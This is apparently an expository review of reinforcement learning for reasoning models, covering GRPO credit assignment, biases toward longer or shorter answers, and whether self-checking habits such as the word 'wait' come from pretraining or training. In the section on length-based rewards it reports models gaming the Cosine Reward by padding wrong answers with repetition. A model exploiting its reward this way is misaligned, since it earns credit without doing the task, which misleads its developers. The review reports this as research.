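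It takes many samples to distinguish useful text from useless text by the credit each receives. Suppose 4 answers in a group of 16 are right, and a useless phrase appears in 2 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Its total credit is 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero. A useful step that appears in 3 right answers and 3 wrong ones gets 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about +3.5. But in a single group, the useless phrase could by chance appear in 3 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which would give it +2.3.

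The total credit of an irrelevant phrase that appears in half of the answers varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 per group. A step that also appears in half of the answers but raises the success rate from 22.5% to 27.5% earns an average credit of only about 0.46 per group, too little to distinguish from chance in any one group. Over n groups, the step's credit grows in proportion to n, while the chance variation grows with the square root of n. After about 170 groups, the credit is three times the chance variation. R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions at each training step, so this would take little more than five training steps.

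That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the step is the same in every problem, that the model doesn't change, and that the useless phrase appears independently of anything useful. If a model habitually writes "let me be careful" just before a real check, the phrase will appear more often in right answers, and no amount of averaging will separate the effect of the phrase from that of the check. Training then makes both more common, so a reflection marker can spread even if it does nothing itself.

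### A toy model of selection

Suppose a share q of the model's answers contains a checking step, and that the step raises the chance of a right answer by d. An answer with the step then beats the average answer by (1 − q)·d. If training increases the share in proportion both to how common the step already is and to how far it beats the average, then

dq/dt = η·q·(1 − q)·d

where η sets the speed of learning. This is an idealization, with a single behaviour, a fixed benefit and an unlimited supply of samples. Biologists use the same equation for a gene with a constant advantage.

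Under this equation the odds, q/(1 − q), grow exponentially, and the time to reach 50% from a starting share q₀ is ln((1 − q₀)/q₀) / (η·d). With d = 0.2 and η = 0.05 per training step, a checking step that starts in 1% of answers reaches 50% after about 460 training steps. One that starts in one answer in a million is 10,000 times rarer but takes only about three times as long, or 1,380 training steps.

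This favours the creation account, but it depends on a generous assumption about how updates work. In the simplest form of gradient training, the algorithm reinforces a behaviour only when it is sampled, so a rare behaviour gets few pushes. Each push also changes a small share by less than a large one. For a choice between two behaviours, this gives a second factor of q(1 − q), and the times become very different.

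| Starting share | Time to 50%, toy model | Time to 50%, simplest gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | about 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | about 1,000,000 |

The times are in units of 1/(η·d). Real training probably falls between the two columns, because GRPO gives a lone right answer a large advantage and common optimizers enlarge updates to weights whose recent updates have been small. Neither column gives the number of steps a real model would take.

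Both columns also assume that the behaviour appears at its average rate, however rare it is. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step, so a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear about once in 2,000 steps and about five times in the whole run. An appearance has an effect only if the answer's score differs from others in its group. At q = 0, neither equation allows any growth. *STaR* had the same limit on questions its model never answered correctly.

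In practice this limit is looser than it sounds. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so "never" means "too rarely to turn up in the samples". Training one behaviour can also make related ones more common. A model that learns to check simple sums may begin checking equations, even though training never reinforced that directly. The toy model leaves out this effect, which is probably the best reason to think that reinforcement learning can reach beyond what the base model would have sampled.

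Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied this kind of selection in models small enough to analyse. The task was to multiply together 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples wrote out the running product, and the rest gave only the answer. After pretraining, the model wrote out the running product about a quarter of the time and got those answers right. Otherwise it guessed. Its most probable output was a short guess, so it did no better than chance when it always chose the most likely token. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised its accuracy to 100%, and its answers grew from 1 token to 50.

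Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time. If the algorithm keeps only the right answers and refits the model to them, as *STaR* does, the odds of a long answer double each round. Long answers pass 50% after seven rounds if they start at 1%, and after 20 rounds if they start at one in a million. This is the toy model with a fixed doubling per round. But the proof requires each round to be long enough for the model to closely match the new mixture, and the number of updates allowed per round is larger when long answers are rarer. So rarity adds few rounds but can make each round much longer.

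The proof also assumes linear models instead of neural networks and a reward that checks the whole chain of thought, and neither assumption holds in RLVR. In the experiments, though, GRPO succeeded with a reward for the final answer alone, while *STaR* became unstable with that reward when the model sampled more randomly.

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained small models to multiply numbers. With five-digit numbers and worked steps in a quarter of the examples, the accuracy of the model's most probable answers rose from almost zero to about 100% during reinforcement learning. The model was already producing correct long solutions some of the time before reinforcement learning, so that training didn't create the skill, although the most probable answers alone would suggest it did. With seven-digit numbers and worked steps in a tenth of the examples, the model didn't learn to write long solutions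 in any of three pretraining runs, so reinforcement learning had none to reinforce.

They then tried a real language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, after fine-tuning it on GSM8K with reasoning in only 5% of the examples. With reinforcement learning, it soon performed as well as a version fine-tuned with reasoning in every example. It then kept improving, producing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data. The team thinks these solutions came from pretraining. In all these experiments, the researchers had put correct worked solutions into the training data, so the experiments test how selection works but can't show whether an ordinary base model already has such solutions to select from.

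### When trying again pays

The toy model takes the benefit d as given, but for self-checking d depends on how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 25% of the time and it can try once more. If it retries whenever its first answer is wrong, and only then, its success rate rises to 44%, so d is 19 percentage points. If it retries after half of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, the rate is 34%. If it retries equally often after right and wrong answers, the rate stays at 25% and d is zero. An outcome reward therefore favours trying again only if the model can already tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than chance.

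In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split an answer into passages that solve the problem and short decisions to stop or try again. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so a good decision to retry gets the same credit as a good calculation. They argue that the drift penalty falls mainly on the solving, because each passage of several hundred tokens adds several hundred penalty terms and each decision adds about one. Training would then hold the model's solving close to the reference while leaving its decisions free to change.

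The claim about equal credit follows from the GRPO formula, though Zhao and colleagues leave clipping out of their main analysis. The claim about the penalty is doubtful. Their analysis assumes that GRPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, as they say it does. DeepSeek says that PPO does this, while GRPO adds the penalty directly to the objective. DeepSeek's penalty was also tiny, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* matched DeepSeek's accuracy without one.

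Their experiment is more convincing than the argument about the penalty. They trained two versions of the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, one by imitating solutions that contained reflection and the other by reinforcement learning. They tested both on other sizes, with 100 problems per size. On three-digit by six-digit problems, the imitation-trained model scored 49% and the reinforcement-trained model 90%. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the scores were 0% and 34%.

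Zhao and colleagues traced most of the gap to the decisions about whether to reject an answer. As the numbers got longer, the reinforcement-trained model's first attempts fell from about 80% right to below 20%, but it still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. The imitator almost stopped rejecting wrong answers on the harder problems. Under their formula for repeated attempts, a model that is right 20% of the time per attempt, keeps every right answer and retries after half of the wrong ones will end up right 33% of the time instead of 20%. The imitator's first attempts also got worse faster, so these decisions don't explain the whole gap. The formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which is unlikely if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

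Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, ask when retrying within one long answer works better than starting over. If a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, about one fresh attempt in 194 succeeds. With 100 steps, about one in 38,000 does. The number of fresh attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

In Wolf and colleagues' model of retrying, the base model proposes a solution, reflects on it and marks one step as wrong. Marking a step makes it less likely in later attempts, which can restart from any earlier point that the model hasn't rejected. Marking an early mistake rules out every solution that continues from it, while rejecting a finished solution rules out only one of very many. They prove that if reflection finds the first wrong step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only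 polynomially, roughly as the number of steps times the number of options at each step.

The gain disappears if the model notices only late mistakes. If a solution has 100 steps and reflection catches errors only in the second half until none remain there, the chance of getting the first step right would stay at its starting value for about 2⁵⁰ attempts. Wolf and colleagues also show that encouraging steps that merely look right can lower the chance of success, because those steps may be wrong.

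The result rests on four assumptions:

- The base model gives some minimum probability to a correct next step from any point on a correct path.
- After failing in the same way enough times, the model can find the first wrong step with at least some fixed probability.
- A step that the model has marked as wrong becomes less likely in later attempts.
- The model doesn't return to a line of reasoning that it has already rejected.

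The first assumption restates the rule about unsampled behaviour, since retrying doesn't help if the base model can't produce the right step. Wolf and colleagues found that the last assumption often fails in real reasoning models. The models they studied sometimes looped back to reasoning they had already rejected, and this accounted for many of the failed solutions.

They tested the second assumption by inserting one error into arithmetic and equation-solving traces and asking a small Qwen model to find it. The model often picked the right step and sometimes a later one. Finding an inserted error in these traces is easier than finding one's own mistake in an olympiad problem. They also stopped a small model trained on R1's solutions at intervals while it worked on AIME 2025 problems, and measured how often it succeeded from each point. In successful solutions, the success rate mostly climbed,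 with some reversals. Most self-corrections changed it very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

Wolf and colleagues connect this to RLVR with a second theorem. They treat training as a series of stages, each adding one more attempt to the end of an answer, and show that the best extra attempt uses their rule of making marked steps less likely. If reflection is right 70% of the time, for instance, each mark should cut a step's odds to 43% of what they were. They say that this is not a model of the full training dynamics. The theorem identifies the best policy at each stage, but it doesn't show that GRPO would find that policy, because it leaves out sampled groups, advantages and shared weights.

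## Why responses grow longer, and when they do not

Checking a result or starting again takes extra tokens, so a model that learns to do either will usually write longer answers. DeepSeek interpreted the growth of R1-Zero's solutions this way. But whether answers grow can also depend on factors that have little to do with reasoning: a division in the update rule, the form of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the limit on how many tokens the model may write.

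### Longer attempts that solve more problems

An outcome reward is 1 for a right answer whether the response has 300 tokens or 30,000. If 5,000 extra tokens of checking raise the chance of success from 40% to 41%, the average reward rises, so training favours the extra checking. Wherever longer attempts solve even slightly more problems, responses should therefore tend to grow until something else limits their length.

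There is good evidence that longer attempts can solve more problems. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on solutions that other models had written for the MATH training problems, keeping only those with right answers. One set contained short solutions from an ordinary mathematics model, and the other contained long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, with checks and changes of approach.

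With more training data, the models trained on short solutions stalled below 55% on 500 MATH test problems, while those trained on long solutions passed 70% and were still improving at 3.5 billion tokens of training text. Reinforcement learning afterwards added more than 3 points to the long-solution models and almost nothing to the short-solution models. The two sets of solutions came from different teachers and differed in more than length, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

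Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to imitate R1's solutions. With a limit of 3,000 tokens per answer, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, and with 8,000 tokens it scored 33.3%. On MATH, the same change raised its score from 60.1% to 88.1%. But a model that runs out of tokens before it states an answer gets no credit, even if most of what it wrote was padding. The comparison therefore shows that this model needed room to finish, but not that it needed all the text it wrote.

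### Dividing by length

GRPO is supposed to raise the average reward. Liu and colleagues worked out what that goal implies for each token. The gradient, which is the direction in which to move the weights, is an average over sampled answers yᵢ of

(rᵢ − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of yᵢ)

Here ∇ log π is the direction that makes a token more probable, and b is a baseline such as the group's mean reward. Subtracting b changes nothing on average, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers others by the same total. (The group mean includes the answer's own reward, but in a group of 16 this only shrinks every weight to 15/16 of its size.)

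This formula gives every token the weight rᵢ − b regardless of the answer's length, so a longer answer adds more terms to the sum. GRPO, as DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath*, replaces the sum over tokens with an average, so each token's weight becomes Aᵢ/|yᵢ|, where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the answer. In the group from the previous section, 4 of 16 answers are right.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token in GRPO |
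|---|---|---|
| Right, 500 tokens | +1.73 | +0.0035 |
| Right, 5,000 tokens | +1.73 | +0.00035 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0012 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.00012 |

Without the division, every token of both wrong answers would have the weight −0.58. With it, each token of the 5,000-token wrong answer is penalized less than each token of the shorter one, including the tokens where the model could have stopped but continued. Liu and colleagues conclude that the division biases the model toward longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right.

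These two preferences have opposite effects on length, so the bias doesn't automatically lengthen answers. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the two effects would cancel if right and wrong answers were equally long.

A simple model shows when they don't. Suppose the model stops after each token with some fixed small probability, and training can only adjust that probability. Without the division, a group's push towards longer answers is proportional to the sum of Aᵢ·|yᵢ|. With the division, it is proportional to the sum of −Aᵢ/|yᵢ|. Now suppose the 4 right answers have 1,000 tokens each, 6 of the wrong ones have 500 and the other 6 have 5,000. The first sum is about −12,000, which means shorter answers. The second is about +0.0007, which means longer ones. (The units differ, so only the signs are comparable.)

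The division reverses the direction here because it gives the 5,000-token failures almost no weight. The main remaining contrast is between the 500-token answers, which failed, and the 1,000-token answers, which succeeded. This is only a sketch, since when a real model stops depends on what it has written so far, but it suggests that the bias matters most when a model's failures include both hasty answers and very long ones.

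Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), does not divide by the answer's length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. It divides by a constant, such as the token limit, which affects all answers equally. They compared it with GRPO on a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion weights, using MATH problems and a reward of 1 or 0. Under both algorithms, answers got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this, and its wrong answers on the test problems were much shorter than GRPO's, with about the same accuracy.

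Responses still grew after the correction, but by less, which fits the idea that longer attempts help. The extra growth without the correction brought no detectable improvement on the tests. The experiment removes two divisions at once, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the division by length.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a small Llama model that they had first given extra pretraining on mathematics. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, as in DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length. They warn that someone who saw only the GRPO curves could wrongly conclude that long reasoning had emerged. They also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model. Its score on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, rose from 5 correct (16.7%) to 13 (43.3%), with responses of at most 3,000 tokens.

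The bias can also arise with PPO. PPO's formula has no division by length, but Liu and colleagues found one in all five open-source PPO programs they examined, including the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* shows that the accuracy gain doesn't depend on GRPO, but it is weaker evidence that the growth in length doesn't, because its growing answers may share a cause with GRPO's.

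### Whether R1-Zero's training had the bias

*DeepSeek-R1* gives the objective with a single probability ratio for each whole answer and no division by length. As written, this objective does not have the bias, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

DeepSeek probably didn't run the formula in that form. If an update made every token of a 5,000-token answer just 0.05% more probable, the whole answer would become about 12 times as probable. DeepSeek's clipping took effect at a factor of 11, so almost any update to a long answer would trigger it. DeepSeek also explained its choice of clipping value by the effect on individual tokens. Its code therefore probably compared probabilities token by token, as *DeepSeekMath* does, and may have kept that paper's average over tokens as well, though nobody outside the company can confirm that without the code.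 Liu and colleagues claim only that the bias may have contributed to the growth.

Their measurements give some indirect evidence. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and measured the length of the answers in characters, leaving out those that hit the token limit.

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

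Right and wrong answers lengthened by almost the same factor. If the lighter penalty on long failures had driven most of the growth, wrong answers would probably have lengthened more. This is only weak evidence against the bias as the main cause, because R1-Zero solved many hard questions that the base model failed, which raises the average length of its right answers. Also, training that lengthens failed answers can lengthen successful ones, since the same weights produce both.

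### The drift penalty

DeepSeek suggests that PPO's usual form of the drift penalty may hold length down. PPO applies the penalty at every token, so the total grows with the length of the answer. If the trained model drifts from the reference by an average of 0.1 in log-probability per token, and the penalty has DeepSeek's weight of 0.001, a 500-token answer loses 0.05 of reward. A 5,000-token answer loses 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

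In GRPO, the penalty on later tokens doesn't count against the earlier decision to keep writing, so it gives no direct reason to stop.

Yeo and colleagues found signs that a penalty for drifting from the base model limited answer length in their PPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model built for mathematics, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Answers got shorter and then longer again, but never longer than the base model's. As they lengthened, the measured distance from the base model fell. The team therefore suspects that the penalty was pulling the model back toward its original, longer answers, and that the later increase did not come from learning to reason at length.

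Zeng's group, which wrote *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had earlier attributed the initial drop in response length to the model giving up long answers written as computer code. Yeo and colleagues tested this and found that answers with code were shorter than answers without it, and that both kinds got shorter at first.

In the same run, accuracy improved without longer answers, rising from 52.0% to 77.4% on MATH and from 13.3% to 23.3% on AIME 2024. The training limit was 4,096 tokens, so the model had little room for very long solutions in any case.

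Liu and colleagues argue that RLVR doesn't need the penalty. The penalty comes from training with a learned judge of human preferences, which becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. A verifier that checks a final answer doesn't have this weakness. Many later runs leave the penalty out, which makes the effects of the other causes easier to see.

### Running into the token limit

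A token limit can hold length down without an explicit length penalty, because an unfinished answer earns no reward. The limit on R1-Zero's answers had this effect until the researchers doubled it.

Yeo and colleagues had much more trouble with a length limit. They applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B after trace fine-tuning on QwQ's long solutions. Answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens. Both models' answers grew until many hit the limit, and accuracy fell, in some iterations to near zero. Llama, the weaker of the two in mathematics, fluctuated more. The share of answers that hit the limit eventually levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the lost rewards had begun to discourage overlong answers.

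So the simple reward did not discourage overlong responses until they had already caused damage. Moonshot had reported similar instability in training Kimi k1.5 and responded by penalizing length.

A higher token limit doesn't always help. In a separate test with a reward designed to control length, Yeo and colleagues trained Llama with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, using the same number of samples each time. The 8,000-token model did better than the other two. They think a model needs more training before it can use a longer limit well.

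### Putting length into the reward

To stop the runaway growth, Yeo and colleagues replaced the reward of 1 or 0 with one that also depends on length. They call it the Cosine Reward, because it follows part of a cosine curve between a value for the shortest answers and a value for answers near the limit. It obeys three rules:

- A right answer always earns more than a wrong one.
- Among right answers, shorter ones earn more.
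- Among wrong answers, longer ones lose less.

An answer that reaches the length limit gets a separate penalty. The reward still comes once, at the end, and depends only on the finished answer.

The last two rules are the same two preferences that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO's division by length. Liu and colleagues treat them as an error to remove, but Yeo and colleagues introduced them on purpose, so that the model would think for longer when it was unlikely to succeed. In Yeo and colleagues' tests on Llama, the Cosine Reward kept both length and training accuracy much steadier than the simple reward did, and scores on other tests improved. But the model was collapsing under the simple reward, so any reward that prevented collapse would have looked good in comparison. The result is therefore little evidence that the preference for long wrong answers helped. The improvement may have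 come from the preference for short right answers and the penalty at the limit.

When the team made the reward for right answers increase with length, the answers grew explosively. Answers also got longer when the team lowered the reward for right answers relative to that for wrong ones, which Yeo and colleagues compare to risk aversion. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering has a positive expected reward when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, that threshold rises to 75%, so the model does better to keep working until its chances improve.

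With enough training, the models learned to exploit the Cosine Reward. On hard questions they padded their answers with repetition, because a long wrong answer is penalized less than a short one and repeating text is much easier than solving the problem. As the answers grew longer, the word "alternatively", which the team used as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common. The incentive to pad was strongest when training accuracy was low, because more of the answers were wrong and could benefit from extra length.

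Yeo and colleagues countered this with a penalty on repeated sequences of words. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves, because a single penalty at the end of the answer didn't identify where the repetition was. Answers got shorter and scores improved. They also gave the penalty and the correctness reward separate discount factors, which set how far back from the end of the answer each one reaches. When the correctness reward reached back only a short way, the model switched approaches more often, abandoned promising ones too early and scored worse.

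### Runs in which answers got shorter or stayed the same

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier, mainly to study errors in the reward. The median answer got shorter in both models, both with a correct verifier and with one whose verdicts they reversed for 10% of the groups. Scores rose a great deal at the same time. With the correct verifier, Qwen3 went from 0.49 to 0.90 and GLM4 from 0.61 to 0.91, on a scale where 1 means that every program passes every test.

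This run divided by answer length, as GRPO does, and had no drift penalty, so on the simplest reading of the bias its answers should have grown. Much of the reason they didn't is that both models already wrote long reasoning, full of paragraphs that opened with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and some early answers used up the 4,096-token limit without producing any code. An answer without a code block scored −0.25 and one with a completely wrong program scored 0, so finishing sooner was the easiest way to increase the reward.

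Plesner and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they did not count how many answers hit the limit. Without that count, they also can't separate learning to solve the problems from learning to finish in time.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found little change in response length. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts, using either a verifier or a learned judge of answer quality. On 500 MATH problems, the median answer was 466 tokens for the base model and between 433 and 557 for the trained models. Training with a verifier on mathematics problems still raised MATH accuracy from 71.6% to 79.8% and the AIME score from 7.7% to 14.3%.

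The model learned to solve more problems in about the same number of tokens, and better formatting can explain little of the gain. Yin and colleagues sorted the errors and found that reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while format errors were rare throughout. Another language model did most of the sorting, with some checks by hand.

Yin and colleagues weighted every token in a batch equally and had no drift penalty, so neither cause affected response length. But their training was short, producing about 61,000 answers of at most 3,072 tokens each, compared with 5.3 million answers for R1-Zero. A model that would eventually learn to write very long solutions might not have started doing so by then.

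| Run | Division by answer length | Drift penalty | What happened to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, GRPO | Yes | No | Kept growing after gains slowed |
| Liu and colleagues, Dr. GRPO | No | No | Grew, without the runaway phase |
| Yeo and colleagues, from a base model | Yes, by Liu and colleagues' list of programs | Yes | Fell, then recovered to no more than its starting level |
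| Plesner and colleagues | Yes | No | Fell |
| Yin and colleagues | No | No | Stayed about the same |

The division by length was used both in runs where answers grew and in runs where they shrank, so it can't by itself determine which happens. The starting length seems to matter at least as much. Training favors shorter answers when a model starts out writing past the length limit, whereas a model that starts with brief answers has room to lengthen them.

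The kind of reward also affects length. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) rewarded a chain of thought by the log-probability the model then assigned to the known correct answer, rather than by checking the model's own answer. The chain of thought got shorter at first in every experiment. On mathematics with short answers, it later recovered its length. On tasks with long, free-form answers, it stayed very short, and the model did about as well as one trained to answer without reasoning. In mathematics, the ordinary right-or-wrong reward didn't cause this shortening.

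A likely reason is that a logarithmic reward falls sharply when a chain of thought is misleading. If reasoning lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.001, a reward equal to the probability falls by about 0.5, but its logarithm falls by 6.2. Early in training, the reasoning is unreliable, so writing less is safer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the chains long by rewarding length or penalizing drift, but performance suffered.

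Long reasoning may not help with audio either. Many questions about a recording depend on hearing it correctly, and extra text gives a model more chances to invent things. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat both a collapse in reasoning length and unbounded growth as failures. They trained a model on about 40,000 questions about sound clips, rewarding right answers and reasoning that met a changing list of criteria, such as reference to what was actually audible. Because longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, they also added a penalty proportional to length. They report that length settled at a stable level. Since their reward combined opposing pressures on length, this result doesn't establish what a right-or-wrong reward alone would do to reasoning about audio.

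### What a length curve can indicate

Most published curves show average length, which can fall even when the typical answer gets longer. Yin and colleagues also tested their models on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding chat requests. The base model averaged 1,444 tokens per answer and the version trained with a verifier on mathematics averaged 861, but the median rose from 613 tokens to 734. The average fell because the trained model ran on to the 4,096-token limit in only 3.2% of its answers, compared with 25.6% for the base model.

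The share of answers that hit the length limit is often more informative than the average length. If that share rises while accuracy falls, the model is probably being cut off before it finishes, as in the collapse Yeo and colleagues reported. If the share falls while accuracy rises, some of the gain may come from finishing more answers. If few answers hit the limit and length keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, padding or a bias in the update rule is the more likely explanation.

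An answer with ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as long to generate, so a method that reaches the same accuracy with shorter answers is better in practice, whatever made them shorter.

But a longer answer is poor evidence of a new ability. In Tsilivis and colleagues' parity task (finding the sign of a product of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1), the model already wrote some long answers before reinforcement learning began, although the jump in length would look like a sudden discovery on a graph.

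## Where self-checking and backtracking come from, and whether they help

Padding and a careful search for errors both make responses longer, so length alone doesn't show whether training created R1-Zero's habit of checking its work and starting over or amplified it. That depends on how much the base model already did this. Whether the habit helps explain the higher scores depends on whether it catches real errors.

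### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base's answers to their 500 MATH questions already contained passages that read like reflection. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, the base model wrote "awkward silence" as a stage direction, then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. In another answer, it found that an equation had no valid solution and proposed checking for a mistake.

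These examples rule out the strongest version of the creation account, in which the base model has no such habit. They are weaker evidence about how common the habit was. Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and counted the question as reflective if any of the eight contained reflection. If only 5% of answers contained reflection, about a third of the questions would still count. An increase from 5% to nearly all answers would be a large change, even though training had not created the habit.

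The base model probably learned to check itself and backtrack from ordinary web text, since people often think aloud on forums. Hidden training on chat-style answers is a less likely source, because when Liu and colleagues gave several base models a question without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer it.

DeepSeek has acknowledged that its crawl contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which complicates this a little. DeepSeek says the crawl ended before OpenAI released o1, so those pages probably held ordinary chatbot answers with little backtracking. Nobody outside the company can search the corpus to check.

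In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), the company Essential AI planted mistakes in chains of thought and tested whether partly trained models could still reach the right answer. It found that self-correction emerges during pretraining. One plausible reason is that some web pages contain a mistake followed by its correction, and a model that can recognize the mistake will predict the correction better.

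Habits in the base model may also determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four of them: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the goal towards the starting point). They trained two 3-billion-weight base models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, on the arithmetic puzzle that TinyZero used. The Qwen model, which had shown more of the four habits from the start, improved substantially, while the Llama model soon stopped improving under the same training.

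Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on a small number of examples that contained these habits. Reinforcement learning afterwards improved it about as much as it had improved the Qwen model. Examples that reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they contained the habits.

Because Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits and kept the rest of the training the same, their experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of different base models. But the puzzle rewards exactly these habits, and they expect the useful habits to depend on the task.

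### Following one word through training

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word "wait" in sampled solutions to 500 MATH test problems at successive stages of open models' training. They treated a model as lacking the word if it wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens.

They found 18 runs that applied outcome rewards directly to such a base model, a method called zero-RL. Most were published, including several from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, and a few were their own. The nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18 runs. The table shows four of these runs and, for comparison, a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions.

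| Model | Training | MATH before | MATH after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, 32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% | 76.0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Zero-RL | 21.4% | 75.8% | under 0.01 |
| General-Reasoner, 4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% | 79.0% | 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Trace fine-tuning | 35.8% | 89.5% | 3.25 |

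The 32-billion-weight *Open-Reasoner-Zero* model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, the models hardly ever opened a sentence with the substitutes "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check". Developers had fine-tuned 14 other models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that didn't use "wait". By contrast, 13 of these wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and the other, from Nvidia, tended to use "but" and "perhaps" instead.

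The median gain of 42.9 points exaggerates how much mathematics the models learned, because some of the base models scored badly only under the prompt used for the test. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 0% of the same 500 problems with DeepSeek's template, 50.6% with Qwen's own, and 69.0% with no template. The final score of 76.0% is 7 points above that no-template score, but 59 points above Kou and colleagues' starting score. The comparison is rough because the two groups sampled answers differently, but much of the gain in that run may have come from learning to answer in the expected form.

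If a run mostly taught the model to answer properly, it isn't evidence that reasoning improves without reflection. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is stronger evidence because it also reached 48.1% on AIME 2024.

Kou and colleagues left out published runs when their own test gave less than half the accuracy the developers had reported, or when too many answers hit the length limit. They adopted this rule after some early tests had gone badly, which could look convenient, but without it the word is still nearly absent in 22 of 23 runs.

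The study's small scale is a more serious limitation. None of these models has more than 32 billion weights, and Kou and colleagues' own runs lasted 400 steps. In R1-Zero's much longer run, "wait" became frequent only after step 8,000. So the study can't settle whether R1-Zero's training would have produced the word without help from pretraining.

General-Reasoner is the one exception. It started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote it more than a hundred times as often, mostly in what look like real self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine."

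Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model. One stage of Qwen3's pretraining had a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic data, though it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. Applying the same recipe to the larger Qwen3-14B-Base left the word just below the threshold, at 0.04 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues' own run from the 4-billion-weight base ended at 0.03, after a brief rise to 0.08.

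Each of these is a single run, so chance could explain the differences. Still, General-Reasoner is the best evidence here for what defenders of the creation account reply, that text can be extremely rare in the base model and common after training. Defenders of amplification can point out that the base model wrote the word once. Even after the increase, General-Reasoner wrote it less than a tenth as often as the model fine-tuned on R1's solutions.

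### How OLMo-3 acquired the word

The clearest record of the word's origin comes from OLMo-3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could tell when the change happened in a single model of 7 billion weights.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | MATH | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
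| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
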